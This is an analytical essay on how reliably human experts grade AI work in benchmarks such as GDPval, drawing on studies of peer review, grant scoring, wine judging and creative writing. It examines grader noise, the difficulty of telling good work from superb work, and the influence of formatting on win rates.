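| 81% | 70% |
| 100% | 82% |

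Random grading errors pull every score towards 50%, raising a weak AI's score and lowering a strong one's. An AI whose work was always better than the expert's would score only 82%, and an observed score of 70% corresponds to an AI whose work is better about 81% of the time. Adding comparisons makes the measured score more precise but doesn't remove this effect.

Three graders who are each right 82% of the time would reach a correct majority verdict about 91% of the time, but only if they make their mistakes independently.

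Disagreement between graders affects the size of the gaps between models more than their order. In this calculation, a true difference of ten points between two models shows up as about six, but the better model stays ahead. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare research ideas written by AI systems. Two experts agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Yet when the team recomputed the ranking 200 times, each time with a random half of the researchers, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.98.

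The 56.8% agreement rate is probably not comparable with GDPval's 71%. A chance-corrected measure of agreement for the verdicts behind the 56.8% was 0.61, which would be impossible if every verdict had named a winner. So many of the disagreements were probably between a tie and a win.

### Where the simple model breaks down

GPT-4o's score shows that graders don't always make mistakes at the same rate. If they did, no AI could score below 18%, but GPT-4o scored 12.5%, even with ties counted in its favor. Graders must have been right at least 87.5% of the time when they compared its work with an expert's.

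This is probably because GPT-4o's work was often much worse, and large gaps are easier to see. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI on investment banking tasks, provides some evidence for this. Bankers compared pairs of AI deliverables without knowing which model had made them. When they compared GPT-5.4 with Grok 4, their preferences very closely matched scores from a detailed checklist, and the gap in those scores was generally large.

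If some comparisons are easy and others hard, the same 71% agreement implies lower average accuracy. Suppose graders are always right on 42% of comparisons and guess at random on the other 58%. They agree on all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, or 71% overall. Their average accuracy is also 71%, not 82%. With no ties and independent errors, 82% is the highest average accuracy consistent with 71% agreement. The lowest is 71%, provided that graders never do worse than chance.

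An AI whose work was better on every task in this mixture would win only 71% of comparisons. If it improved enough to make its advantage obvious on every task, it would win them all. The ceiling on GDPval scores therefore depends on how far apart the deliverables are in quality and whether graders can see the difference, so it is not fixed at 82%.

Ties also make the agreement rate harder to interpret, because it counts as half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. An agreement rate of 71% could mean that graders picked opposite winners in 29% of cases, or that only one of them called a tie in 58% of cases, which is a much milder disagreement. GPT-5 rarely tied, so in most disputes about its work the graders must have picked opposite winners. That is less certain for GPT-5.2, which tied far more often.

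The assumption of independent errors worries me less for its effect on the arithmetic than for what it can hide.

When graders tend to miss the same flaws, they agree more often without being right more often. Suppose an AI's contract looks better than the expert's but contains a flaw that nine in ten graders overlook. Two graders would agree about that contract 82% of the time, even though each had only a one in ten chance of being right.

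*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) compared an AI's work on simulated hearing cases with that of human audiologists. Agreement between single raters was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All four raters still put the AI ahead overall, and it stayed ahead whichever rater the researchers left out. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one rater, but it could still depend on a preference that all four share.

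### Why disagreement may grow near parity

In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work was easier to tell apart from an expert's and less likely to be chosen. Lopsided voting also guarantees some of this agreement. Ignoring ties, a model that wins 12.5% of votes must have an agreement rate of at least 78%, however its wins are spread across the tasks, compared with a minimum of 50% for a model that wins half its votes.

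As a model approaches parity with human experts, obvious failures become rarer and graders more often have to weigh trade-offs. For example, one budget may be easier to read while the other estimates ticket sales more carefully, and two accountants who notice both differences can still weigh them differently.

The review of GPT-5's losses gives a rough check on GDPval's 71% agreement rate between graders. In that review, other experts preferred GPT-5's deliverable in 23% of ratings. If graders agree 71% of the time and ties are rare, they pick opposite winners in about 29% of comparisons. In half of these, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader prefers the human's work and the second prefers GPT-5's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second grader should overturn about 24% of those losses (14.5/61), close to the observed 23%.

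By the same reasoning, a second grader would overturn about 37% of GPT-5's wins. The percentage is higher because there were fewer wins. The two kinds of reversal cancel out, so GPT-5's expected score stays the same.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 71% is an average over all the models, and GPT-5's own agreement rate was probably lower. The reviewers also chose between three grades of failure and one option for disagreeing that GPT-5 had failed, which may have made them more reluctant to disagree.

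Once an AI is well past parity, agreement should rise again, as long as graders can recognize its advantage.

### What the 84.9% can mean

The 84.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 can't be used directly in the formula because it includes ties. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2, it scored about 74% with each tie counted as half a win, and the formula implies that its work was truly better on about 88% of tasks. If it tied as rarely as GPT-5, it scored about 83%, slightly more than the formula allows for a perfect AI. The 71% figure comes from graders who compared 2025 models with experts, so it may not apply to those who graded GPT-5.5.

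GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons. Grading mistakes could account for all of those losses, since graders who are right 82% of the time would wrongly reject 18% of a perfect AI's work. Or the graders may have made no mistakes, and the experts' work really was better in those comparisons. A law firm would want to know which explanation is right, because it could mostly ignore the losses if they were grading mistakes, but if they were real it would need to find out which tasks not to give the model.

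The small rise from GPT-5.4's 83.0% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Progress may have been modest, or the graders may have missed much of it.

An agreement rate for GPT-5.5 would help show whether its losses come from random errors or from clear failures on some tasks. Suppose there were no ties and the expert won 15% of the votes. If random errors caused all of these losses, the votes on every task would split about 85 to 15, and two graders would agree about 75% of the time. If the model clearly failed on 15% of tasks and clearly succeeded on the rest, they would almost always agree. If OpenAI still follows GDPval's original design, which has three graders for each deliverable, it could calculate this rate without extra grading.

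### Mistakes and differences in taste

Graders can also disagree without anybody being wrong. One accountant may want a theatre budget that the board can read in five minutes, and another may want every assumption written out. If the AI's budget is short and the expert's is long, the two accountants may vote differently.

Suppose that on every task 82% of competent experts would prefer one deliverable and 18% the other. Two of them would agree 71% of the time, the same rate as in the error model, even though neither made a mistake. When graders want incompatible things, an AI can win every vote only if its other advantages are large enough to outweigh their tastes. Better graders would not raise this limit on the win rate, but a clearer request might, as might letting the AI ask the manager how much detail she wants.

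Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. When *BankerToolBench* asked bankers about things they might have forgotten to consider, many admitted that they had missed checks they themselves considered critical. One was whether important numbers in a spreadsheet came from formulas or had been typed in, which matters because typed numbers don't update when an assumption changes.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, tried to count both wrong votes and debatable ones. SciArena is a public website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and choose between two AI answers. Team members reviewed 133 public votes and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 9% wrong, and 17% acceptable but debatable, meaning a different vote could also be justified. However, only one team member reviewed each vote, and a reviewer can miss a scientific error as easily as a voter can.

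### Whether graders agree with themselves

Having a grader judge the same work twice helps separate passing lapses from lasting differences between graders. In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) calls the similarity of one judge's repeated verdicts "reliability" and the similarity between judges "consensus", and argues that expertise in wine judging requires both.

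Wine judges can be inconsistent even when scoring the same wine. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes a competition that tested 65 to 70 judges a year by hiding three samples from the same bottle among 30 wines. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, similar to the higher agreement on weak models in GDPval.

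GDPval's graders are probably more consistent, since they compare two files side by side, take nearly two hours and write down their reasons. SciArena's setup is closer to GDPval's. Zhao and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four fields and had a second expert with a similar background compare the same two answers. They also had graders redo their own comparisons at least two weeks later. Two experts agreed 82% of the time on average, while graders repeated their own verdicts 94% of the time.

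Suppose each grader has a settled view of every pair but occasionally departs from it by accident. Graders who repeat 94% of their verdicts would then depart from their settled views about 3% of the time. Two graders with the same settled views would also agree 94% of the time, but different experts agreed only 82% of the time, so their settled views must have differed on about 14% of pairs. The last column of the table shows this estimate for each field, ignoring ties.

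| Field | Two experts agree | Same expert repeats verdict | Settled views differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 94% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% | 5% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 96% | 20% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% | 13% |

Experts in the humanities and social sciences disagreed with each other most, though they were the most consistent when regrading their own work. In healthcare, most of the disagreement seems to come from individual graders' lapses. Each field had only 100 questions, so these differences between fields are rough, and some graders may have remembered their first verdict.

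Graders are more consistent in some settings than in others. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who scored AI answers gave a repeated question exactly the same score 82% of the time, but the test repeated only five questions.

Graders who keep disagreeing may differ in knowledge rather than taste. A lawyer who doesn't know about a legal trap will overlook it both times she grades the same work, and so appear reliable. To find such cases, testers could show graders each other's reasons and let them vote again. A lawyer who had missed the trap would probably change her vote, while one who preferred a shorter memo might not.

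GDPval's graders already explain their verdicts in writing, which provides much of the material for this exercise. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of an expert review at $86, so having graders repeat 200 of their own comparisons would cost about $17,000.

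## Whether graders can tell good work from superb work

Graders can agree about a contract and still be wrong if they all miss the same legal trap, and this risk grows as AI work improves. If most lawyers would overlook a contract's best features, a model can keep getting better at writing contracts without winning many more votes.

### The argument for compression

The argument has three premises: a vote reflects only the differences the grader notices, noticing finer differences between strong pieces of work takes more expertise, and an AI's work may exceed what the grader could have produced. If all three hold, superb work scores little higher than good work.

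The premise about votes is true almost by definition, because a grader who misses the trap can pick the safer contract only by luck or for some unrelated reason. The other two premises are empirical, and might be true of contracts but not of spreadsheets. The argument also depends on the assumption that recognizing superb work takes nearly as much skill as producing it. If judging work is much easier than producing it, an AI can far surpass its graders and still get full credit from them.

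Suppose two AI contracts are identical except that one avoids the trap. A grader notices the difference with probability v and otherwise picks at random. The better contract then wins with probability

v + (1 − v)/2 = (1 + v)/2.

If nine in ten graders would notice the trap, the work that avoids it wins 95% of the time. If only one in five would, that work wins 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 Elo points. The formula doesn't include the cost of falling into the trap, so a clause that saves the client a lot of money can earn fewer votes than a corrected typo if fewer graders notice it.

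The win rate can still reflect part of the difference in quality. If the better contract avoids five such traps and a grader has an independent one in five chance of noticing each, she will notice at least one about 67% of the time. If she picks at random when she notices none, the better contract will win about 84% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. A lawyer who misses one trap because she doesn't know that area of law will probably miss the other four, and then the win rate stays near 60%.

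### Two committees, one pile of papers

Peer review is a good place to look for compression, because experts there have to choose among mostly competent work. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice tested how consistently its reviewers choose. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. As the conference's program chairs, they had sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

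| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting splits over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, the 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%.

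The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced an overlap of slightly less than one paper on average.

Two committees would agree less about the very best papers than about accepted papers in general even if they judged both equally well, so part of this result isn't evidence that experts can't tell good from superb. A paper at the very top of one committee's list is usually there partly because it is good and partly because its reviewers were generous, and the second committee has different reviewers. The two committees' average final scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.586. If their opinions followed bell curves with that correlation, and each committee accepted its favorite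 23% of papers, they would share about 51% of their picks, close to the actual 49%. If each picked only its favorite 3%, they would share about a quarter of their picks, or seven papers, but they actually shared three.

So even if reviewers were equally error-prone at every level of quality, they would agree much less about the top 3% than about the top 23%. The shortfall from seven papers to three suggests that they may also have had more trouble judging the top papers, but a result that low would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The chairs who drew up the lists also considered how much each paper would interest a broad audience, as well as its quality.

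*The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, also suggests that ordinary variation between reviewers is enough to explain the overall split. In its simulation, two committees of three reviewers disagreed about as often as the real ones did in 2021.

### Whether the highest scores go to the best work

Committees could disagree and still be right on average. To test this, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 review scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

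Some of the difference again comes from a narrow range of quality, because accepted papers have similar scores and a correlation shrinks when either quantity hardly varies. If the scores followed a bell curve and the conference took the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones, even if reviewers judged both groups equally well. The gap between 0.15 and the observed 0.05 is a little under twice its standard error. The reviewers were probably worse at judging the stronger papers, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

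Reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers their answers correlated with citations at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use and cite.

Research grants provide far more data, but there is a dispute about what the data mean. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, with lower numbers for better ones. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores produced more publications and citations, even among applicants with similar records. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored applications. Grants scored near zero produced 0.05 more publications in the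 most-cited 0.1% than grants scored near the 10th percentile, and that difference is about as large as the average grant's output of such publications.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you pick one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only 54% of the time. Even among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

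Both findings can be true, because one is about averages and the other is about individual grants. Grants with scores ten points better had about 96 more citations on average, but grants with the same score typically differed by several hundred. An agency that funds thousands of grants benefits from the small average difference, but a reviewer predicting which of two strong applications will do better is close to guessing.

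One of Fang and colleagues' results is evidence against compression. Grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, so reviewers seem to have recognized something in the most exceptional applications. They had more trouble ranking the merely excellent ones, which scored from 3 to 20.

Grant reviewers also have a harder job than GDPval's graders, who judge finished work. The reviewers have to predict from a plan how the research will turn out, so a failed experiment or a rival's discovery can make a sensible score look wrong.

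Erosheva, Martinková and Lee warn about all such evidence in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. They estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score using 72 biomedical grant applications, each scored by three reviewers. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between applications. It was about 0.4 across all 72. When they kept only the best fifth or so, the estimates were low and sometimes exactly zero, although the reviewers and their scores had not changed. A later article, *When zero may not be zero*, also makes this point with NIH data.

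They conclude that scores from reviewers rating the full range of applications can't show whether those reviewers could separate the best ones if that were their task. Head-to-head comparison is a fairer test, because the grader sees both pieces of work and only has to choose between them. The peer-review results are therefore decent evidence that experts rank strong work unreliably in practice, but weaker evidence that they can't do better.

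### Whether more expertise helps

If finer distinctions take more expertise, people with less of it should be worse at judging other people's work. The best-known evidence is Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), which found that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humor, grammar and logic greatly overestimated how well they had done. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that recognizing a right answer takes the same skills as producing one. In one of their studies, students who were weak at grammar graded other students' grammar less accurately than stronger students did.

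The best-known part of this work, on self-assessment, faces statistical objections. Everyone estimates their own performance with some error, and someone at the bottom of the scale has far more room to guess too high than too low. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) bases its account on these limits of the scale. Another objection is regression to the mean. If researchers use the same test to sort people by skill and to measure their errors in self-assessment, someone who had an unlucky day looks both unskilled and overconfident. *Skill and self-knowledge* avoided this problem by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. It found the familiar pattern again, but differences in self-insight explained almost none of it. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* found at best weak evidence of the effect in creative work.

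These objections don't apply to the result about grading other people, because a student's errors in marking a classmate's grammar don't depend on her guess about her own score. But that result is narrow, because writing a correct sentence and correcting someone else's require knowing the same grammatical rules, so the skills of making and judging overlap about as much as they can.

Studies of professional reviewers compare experts with slightly greater experts, and the results are less clear. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) examined 725 biomedical grant applications. Two reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5 and rated their own expertise. Reviewers with more expertise gave harsher scores, perhaps because they spotted more weaknesses, but they agreed no more often about what deserved funding. Among the top 15% of applications,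 both reviewers gave a fundable score in about a third of cases, whatever their expertise. Among the rest, they agreed on rejection in just over 80% of cases.

Most of that contrast comes from where the funding line falls. Random scores with the same average and spread would produce agreement on roughly 35% of the top group and 71% of the rest. Beyond chance, the reviewers showed some agreement about weak applications and little sign of any about strong ones. Nine in ten of them rated their own expertise in the top two bands, so the study can't show how outsiders would grade.

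A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), found a similar result. It analyzed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Reviews by specialists, whom funders pick for their knowledge of an application's topic, showed 15% more disagreement than reviews by general panel members. The researchers had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may disagree more because they know more about the disputes within their field, or because they get the most complicated applications.

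More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy. If half of the specialists know that a proposed blood test is unreliable and nobody on a general panel does, the general panel will agree on a high score and the specialists will split. The specialists' average will still be closer to the truth. Agreement is easy to measure, but the premise about expertise is about accuracy, and these studies have no independent measure of which reviewers were right.

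In one study of AI work, the experts' ratings were too noisy to use. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated plans for a lung cancer study that AI agents had written with and without extra packaged instructions. Two experts rating the same plan differed by more than the average difference between the two kinds of plan. The instructions may have made little difference, or they may have made a difference that the experts couldn't see.

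### Writers and readers

Literary writing shows what can happen when graders differ widely in expertise. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, mostly from leading American creative writing programs, with three AI models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each writer wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. In one condition, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the team first fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works.

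The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers with no special training then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair containing their own passage. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI's passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues give fitted win rates for the fine-tuned model, and the figures for the prompted models are converted from the odds ratios they report.

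| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

With prompting alone, the AI lost badly or won modestly depending on which group graded it. A company could have hired either group and published an accurate win rate. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports an even wider split, with the trained writers preferring the human passage in 82.7% of cases.

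General readers must have rewarded different qualities from the writers. The AI's win rate was 27% with the writers and 57% with general readers. General readers agreed with one another very little on writing quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the writers, but more random mistakes alone would have moved the win rate towards 50%, not past it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers explained their choices mostly by mentioning flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how a particular image or sentence served the whole.

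The trained writers weren't necessarily right. Novels are written to be read, and general readers buy most of them. The trained writers were also judging work by people with the same education, and may share tastes that few others have. The case for relying on experts is much stronger for contracts, because a flaw in a contract can make a client lose in court even if the client enjoyed reading it.

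After the model was fine-tuned, the writers came to prefer the AI's passages too, though by a smaller margin than general readers did. They also agreed with each other more about quality, with a kappa of 0.67, even though the model was close to parity. The graders were the same people the AI had to beat, and on average it beat them. Many of those Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed afterwards said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. If a later model wrote much better passages, it isn't obvious that the same 28 people would notice how much the writing had improved.

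GDPval's graders resemble the trained writers more than the general readers, since they work in the occupation they grade. OpenAI could test whether even they understate the difference between good and superb work by giving the same pairs of deliverables to ordinary practitioners and to a few of the most respected people in the field. The most informative pairs would compare a new model's work with that of an older model that already beats most professionals. If the leading specialists preferred the new model's work 75% of the time and the ordinary practitioners preferred it 55% of the time, the practitioners would be missing much of the improvement. If both groups preferred it 55% of the time, either the improvement was small or the specialists couldn't see it either.

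### Judging is often easier than making

People often judge work they could not produce themselves. A diner can tell that a dish is wonderful without being able to cook it, and editors improve novels they could not have written. Few people can find the two prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm them. A mathematician may need only a day to check a proof she would not have found in ten years, because she only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

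A grader can also learn what she needs to know from good work itself. The accountant who grades the theatre's budget might never have thought to compare the heating bills. But if the AI's budget puts two bills for the same month side by side, she can see that the theatre has paid twice and confirm it in the files. She needs only ordinary competence to recognize the overpayment, even though she would have needed insight to find it herself. If most superb work is like this, graders can keep rewarding improvements in AI work long after AI has surpassed them, and compression will be a minor problem.

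It works in the heating example because the evidence is in one place and the grader can check it without trusting the AI. Marking schoolwork has similar advantages. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared human and AI graders on biology answers from about 800 high-school students. The graders agreed well on the best and worst answers and disagreed mostly about those in the middle, which is the reverse of what compression predicts. They had a detailed marking scheme, so they could tell when an answer was complete. The argument is also about grading work by someone who exceeds the grader, and these students were nowhere near exceeding their teachers.

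Judging work loses much of its advantage over doing it when quality depends on what someone left out. To notice that a merger memo omits a pension liability, the grader has to think of the liability herself. She has to do part of the lawyer's job from scratch, in less time. Even the investment bankers who helped build BankerToolBench forgot checks that they considered critical. A side-by-side comparison helps her notice the omission only if the other memo mentions the liability.

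Graders can also miss superb work when it consists of avoiding trouble. A contract that closes a loophole may differ from an ordinary one by four words, and a grader who doesn't know about the loophole will see only a slightly clumsier sentence. An expert who decides that a patient needs no further tests may write a shorter and less impressive report than one who orders six. Unlike a proof, which lays out every step to be checked, a contract comes with no list of everything that could go wrong.

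Quality that only shows later is even harder to judge. A diner can judge flavor reliably because her enjoyment is the result that matters, but she can't reliably tell whether the oysters will make her ill. Similarly, the theatre's budget depends on a forecast of ticket sales, and two forecasts that look equally sensible in June can turn out very differently by Christmas. Extra skill in reading budgets helps only a little, because the deciding facts don't exist yet. Researchers have found the same problem with scientific ideas, which they can judge before and after someone carries them out.

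So whether votes compress depends on the task. As AI work improves, graders should be able to tell which work is better for longest on tasks such as data cleaning, code that has to pass tests, and spreadsheets whose totals must match the source files. They should lose that ability sooner on legal strategy, diagnosis and business plans. A single win rate across 44 occupations averages over both kinds of work. The share of the AI's remaining losses that come from graders failing to recognize the better work is probably much higher in some occupations than in others.

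### Helping the grader

The simplest way for testers to help graders notice more is to give them extra time, but the measured benefit in grant review is small. Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement was 6% lower for in-depth reviews, in which the reviewer has more responsibility for assessing the application. The extra work may not have caused even that difference, since funders did not assign reviewers at random. The study also cites a recent review of research on training reviewers, which found only ten controlled trials and no clearly effective method.

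Adding graders reduces random error at a predictable rate. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

At the four Norwegian funders, r was between 0.18 and 0.29. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. GDPval's three graders per deliverable had an easier task, so fewer additional graders may be needed there, but the formula shows roughly how slowly reliability improves as more scores are averaged.

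Averaging votes is also a poor way to make up for missing knowledge. In the earlier example, the contracts differ by one trap, which one lawyer in five would notice. If nine lawyers vote separately, the majority picks the safer contract about 73% of the time. The chance that at least one of the nine notices the trap is 87%, so if they compare notes first, and anyone who noticed it can demonstrate it to the others, they pick the safer contract about 93% of the time.

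That calculation assumes that the lawyer who knows the right answer will convince the others. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that when a panel agrees more after a discussion, its members may only have followed an authority or the first opinion they heard. To guard against this, graders could vote privately after the discussion, and testers could check whether a specific point in the files led graders to change their votes.

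Written critiques from an AI could provide some of the same help more cheaply. A useful critique would quote clause 14 and explain that it lets the supplier raise prices without notice, or point out that the budget leaves out a license fee that appears on page 3 of last year's accounts. Pointing out omissions is especially valuable because graders are bad at noticing them but can check such a claim in a minute. Software that highlights typed-in numbers in a spreadsheet provides similar help with one narrow kind of flaw.

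Critiques can also mislead. Suppose an AI critic raises the share of graders who notice the trap from 20% to 80%. If it made no false accusations, the better contract's win rate would rise from 60% to 90%. But suppose it also invents a flaw in the better contract and convinces 30% of graders. If the two effects are independent and graders who believe in both flaws or neither pick at random, the win rate rises only to 75%, which is half the gain. A critic built on the same model as the AI that wrote the contract might also overlook the same traps, which would make graders more confident but no more accurate.

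A fair trial of critiques would therefore need deliverables with known flaws, perhaps planted by the testers. The testers could randomly assign graders to work alone, with extra time, or with an AI critique, and count the real flaws each group found and the imaginary ones it accepted. The extra-time group matters because reading a critique slows graders down, and that alone might improve their grading. Some of the flaws should be omissions, and some should require knowledge that most of the graders lack, since obvious errors would make every method look good.

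## Whether graders reward polish

A grader who misses a trap in a contract can still see which of two contracts looks better. If she votes on that basis, an AI can win by making its work look better. Polish means layout, formatting, length, fluency and visual appeal, as distinct from whether the content is correct and useful. Length counts as polish because a long report can look thorough even when it isn't.

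### When polish misleads

Polish is sometimes part of the job. If the theatre manager wants slides for a meeting with donors, text that runs off the edge of a slide is a fault. Professional branding was part of GDPval's golf-club request, so a grader who rewards it is only following the request.

Polish can also be a sign of care. An accountant who labels every sheet has probably checked the totals too. Suppose half of all accountants are careful, and 90% of the careful ones hand in a neat budget, compared with 30% of the careless ones. Then 75% of neat budgets come from careful accountants, so a manager who has no time to check the sums is right to prefer a neat one.

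Polish misleads graders when it hides weak content. Neatness used to be a useful sign of careful work because it took effort that careless people tended to skip. An AI can lay out a budget in neat columns in seconds, whether or not it has checked the forecast of ticket sales. If careful and careless budgets are equally neat, a manager can't use neatness to tell them apart. A grader who still relies on it will overrate the AI's work.

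### How far polish can move a win rate

Suppose a grader in effect adds an Elo score for substance to one for presentation, and an AI is 50 points behind the expert on substance but 150 ahead on presentation. The AI's total lead is 100 points, so it wins about 64% of comparisons. If both deliverables were equally well presented, it would win about 43%.

The grader doesn't have to value the two equally for this to happen. If she gives presentation a weight of a, the AI's lead is

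−50 + 150 × a,

which reaches zero when a is one third. So she could count each point of substance three times as heavily as each point of presentation and still find the two deliverables equally good.

The 64% score might be fairer for the donor slides, because the donors will see the layout too, but 43% would be much closer to what the client cares about in a tax calculation. The win rate alone doesn't show which of these situations a grader was in.

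### GDPval's scores by file type

GDPval's first round offers some evidence that appearance helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives scores by the type of file submitted, taken from a chart in the GDPval paper.

| File type | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PDF | 46% | not given |
| PowerPoint | 48% | not given |
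| Other | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals win points even when the content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. According to a report on BusinessGhana, OpenAI similarly believed that Claude, which came first, scored so high because of its pleasing graphics rather than "sheer performance". The company had a reason to like this explanation, since a competitor had just beaten its best model on OpenAI's own test.

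Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Claude's drop from 48% on slides to 14% on plain text could therefore mean that AI is worse at those tasks, whatever the format. GPT-5 also did badly on plain text, which fits that explanation.

Claude was 8 points behind GPT-5 on plain text and 9 points ahead on Excel files. Both models did the same tasks, so a difference in tasks can't explain the reversal. Claude had an advantage specific to formatted files. That advantage may have been better layout, or it may have been spreadsheets that worked better, which would count as substance.

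The plain-text scores also come from very few tasks. If the chart's scores include ties, as Claude's overall score of 47.6% does, plain text makes up at most about 7% of the set, or 15 tasks. Claude scored no higher than 50% on any other file type, so a larger share of plain text would have pulled its overall score below 47.6%. With so few tasks, two or three unusual ones could account for much of the gap between the models.

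### A prompt to check the formatting

Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to fix GPT-5's formatting directly. Beforehand, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the team considered egregious formatting errors.

The team wrote a long prompt, mostly about appearance. They told GPT-5 to convert every page or slide to an image, look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, fix any problems and check again. They also banned an unusual type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers. GPT-5 then inspected its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the error rate for PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Near its overall score of 39%, that gain equals about 36 Elo points.

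Better formatting probably explains only part of the gain. The prompt also told the model to check its work for correctness and compare it with the request. At the same time, the team let the model fetch material from the web and had another copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. However, nearly two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors, so fixing them all might have led to a larger gain.

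Most of these repairs were also part of the job. A client who finds black squares in a PDF has good reason to complain, and a grader is right to mark the file down for them. The experiment is decent evidence that graders penalize broken files, but much weaker evidence that an attractive file with poor content can win them over.

### The reasons graders gave

Graders complained most often about missed instructions, not appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues had an AI model sort the graders' written explanations into types of failure. The table combines the detailed categories and shows each total as a share of all comparisons for that model.

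| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

According to the first version of the paper, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, but in these figures missed instructions are a much more common reason. Graders still cited formatting more often than factual errors for all four models. That could mean the models made few factual errors, or that a misplaced chart is easier to spot than a wrong number.

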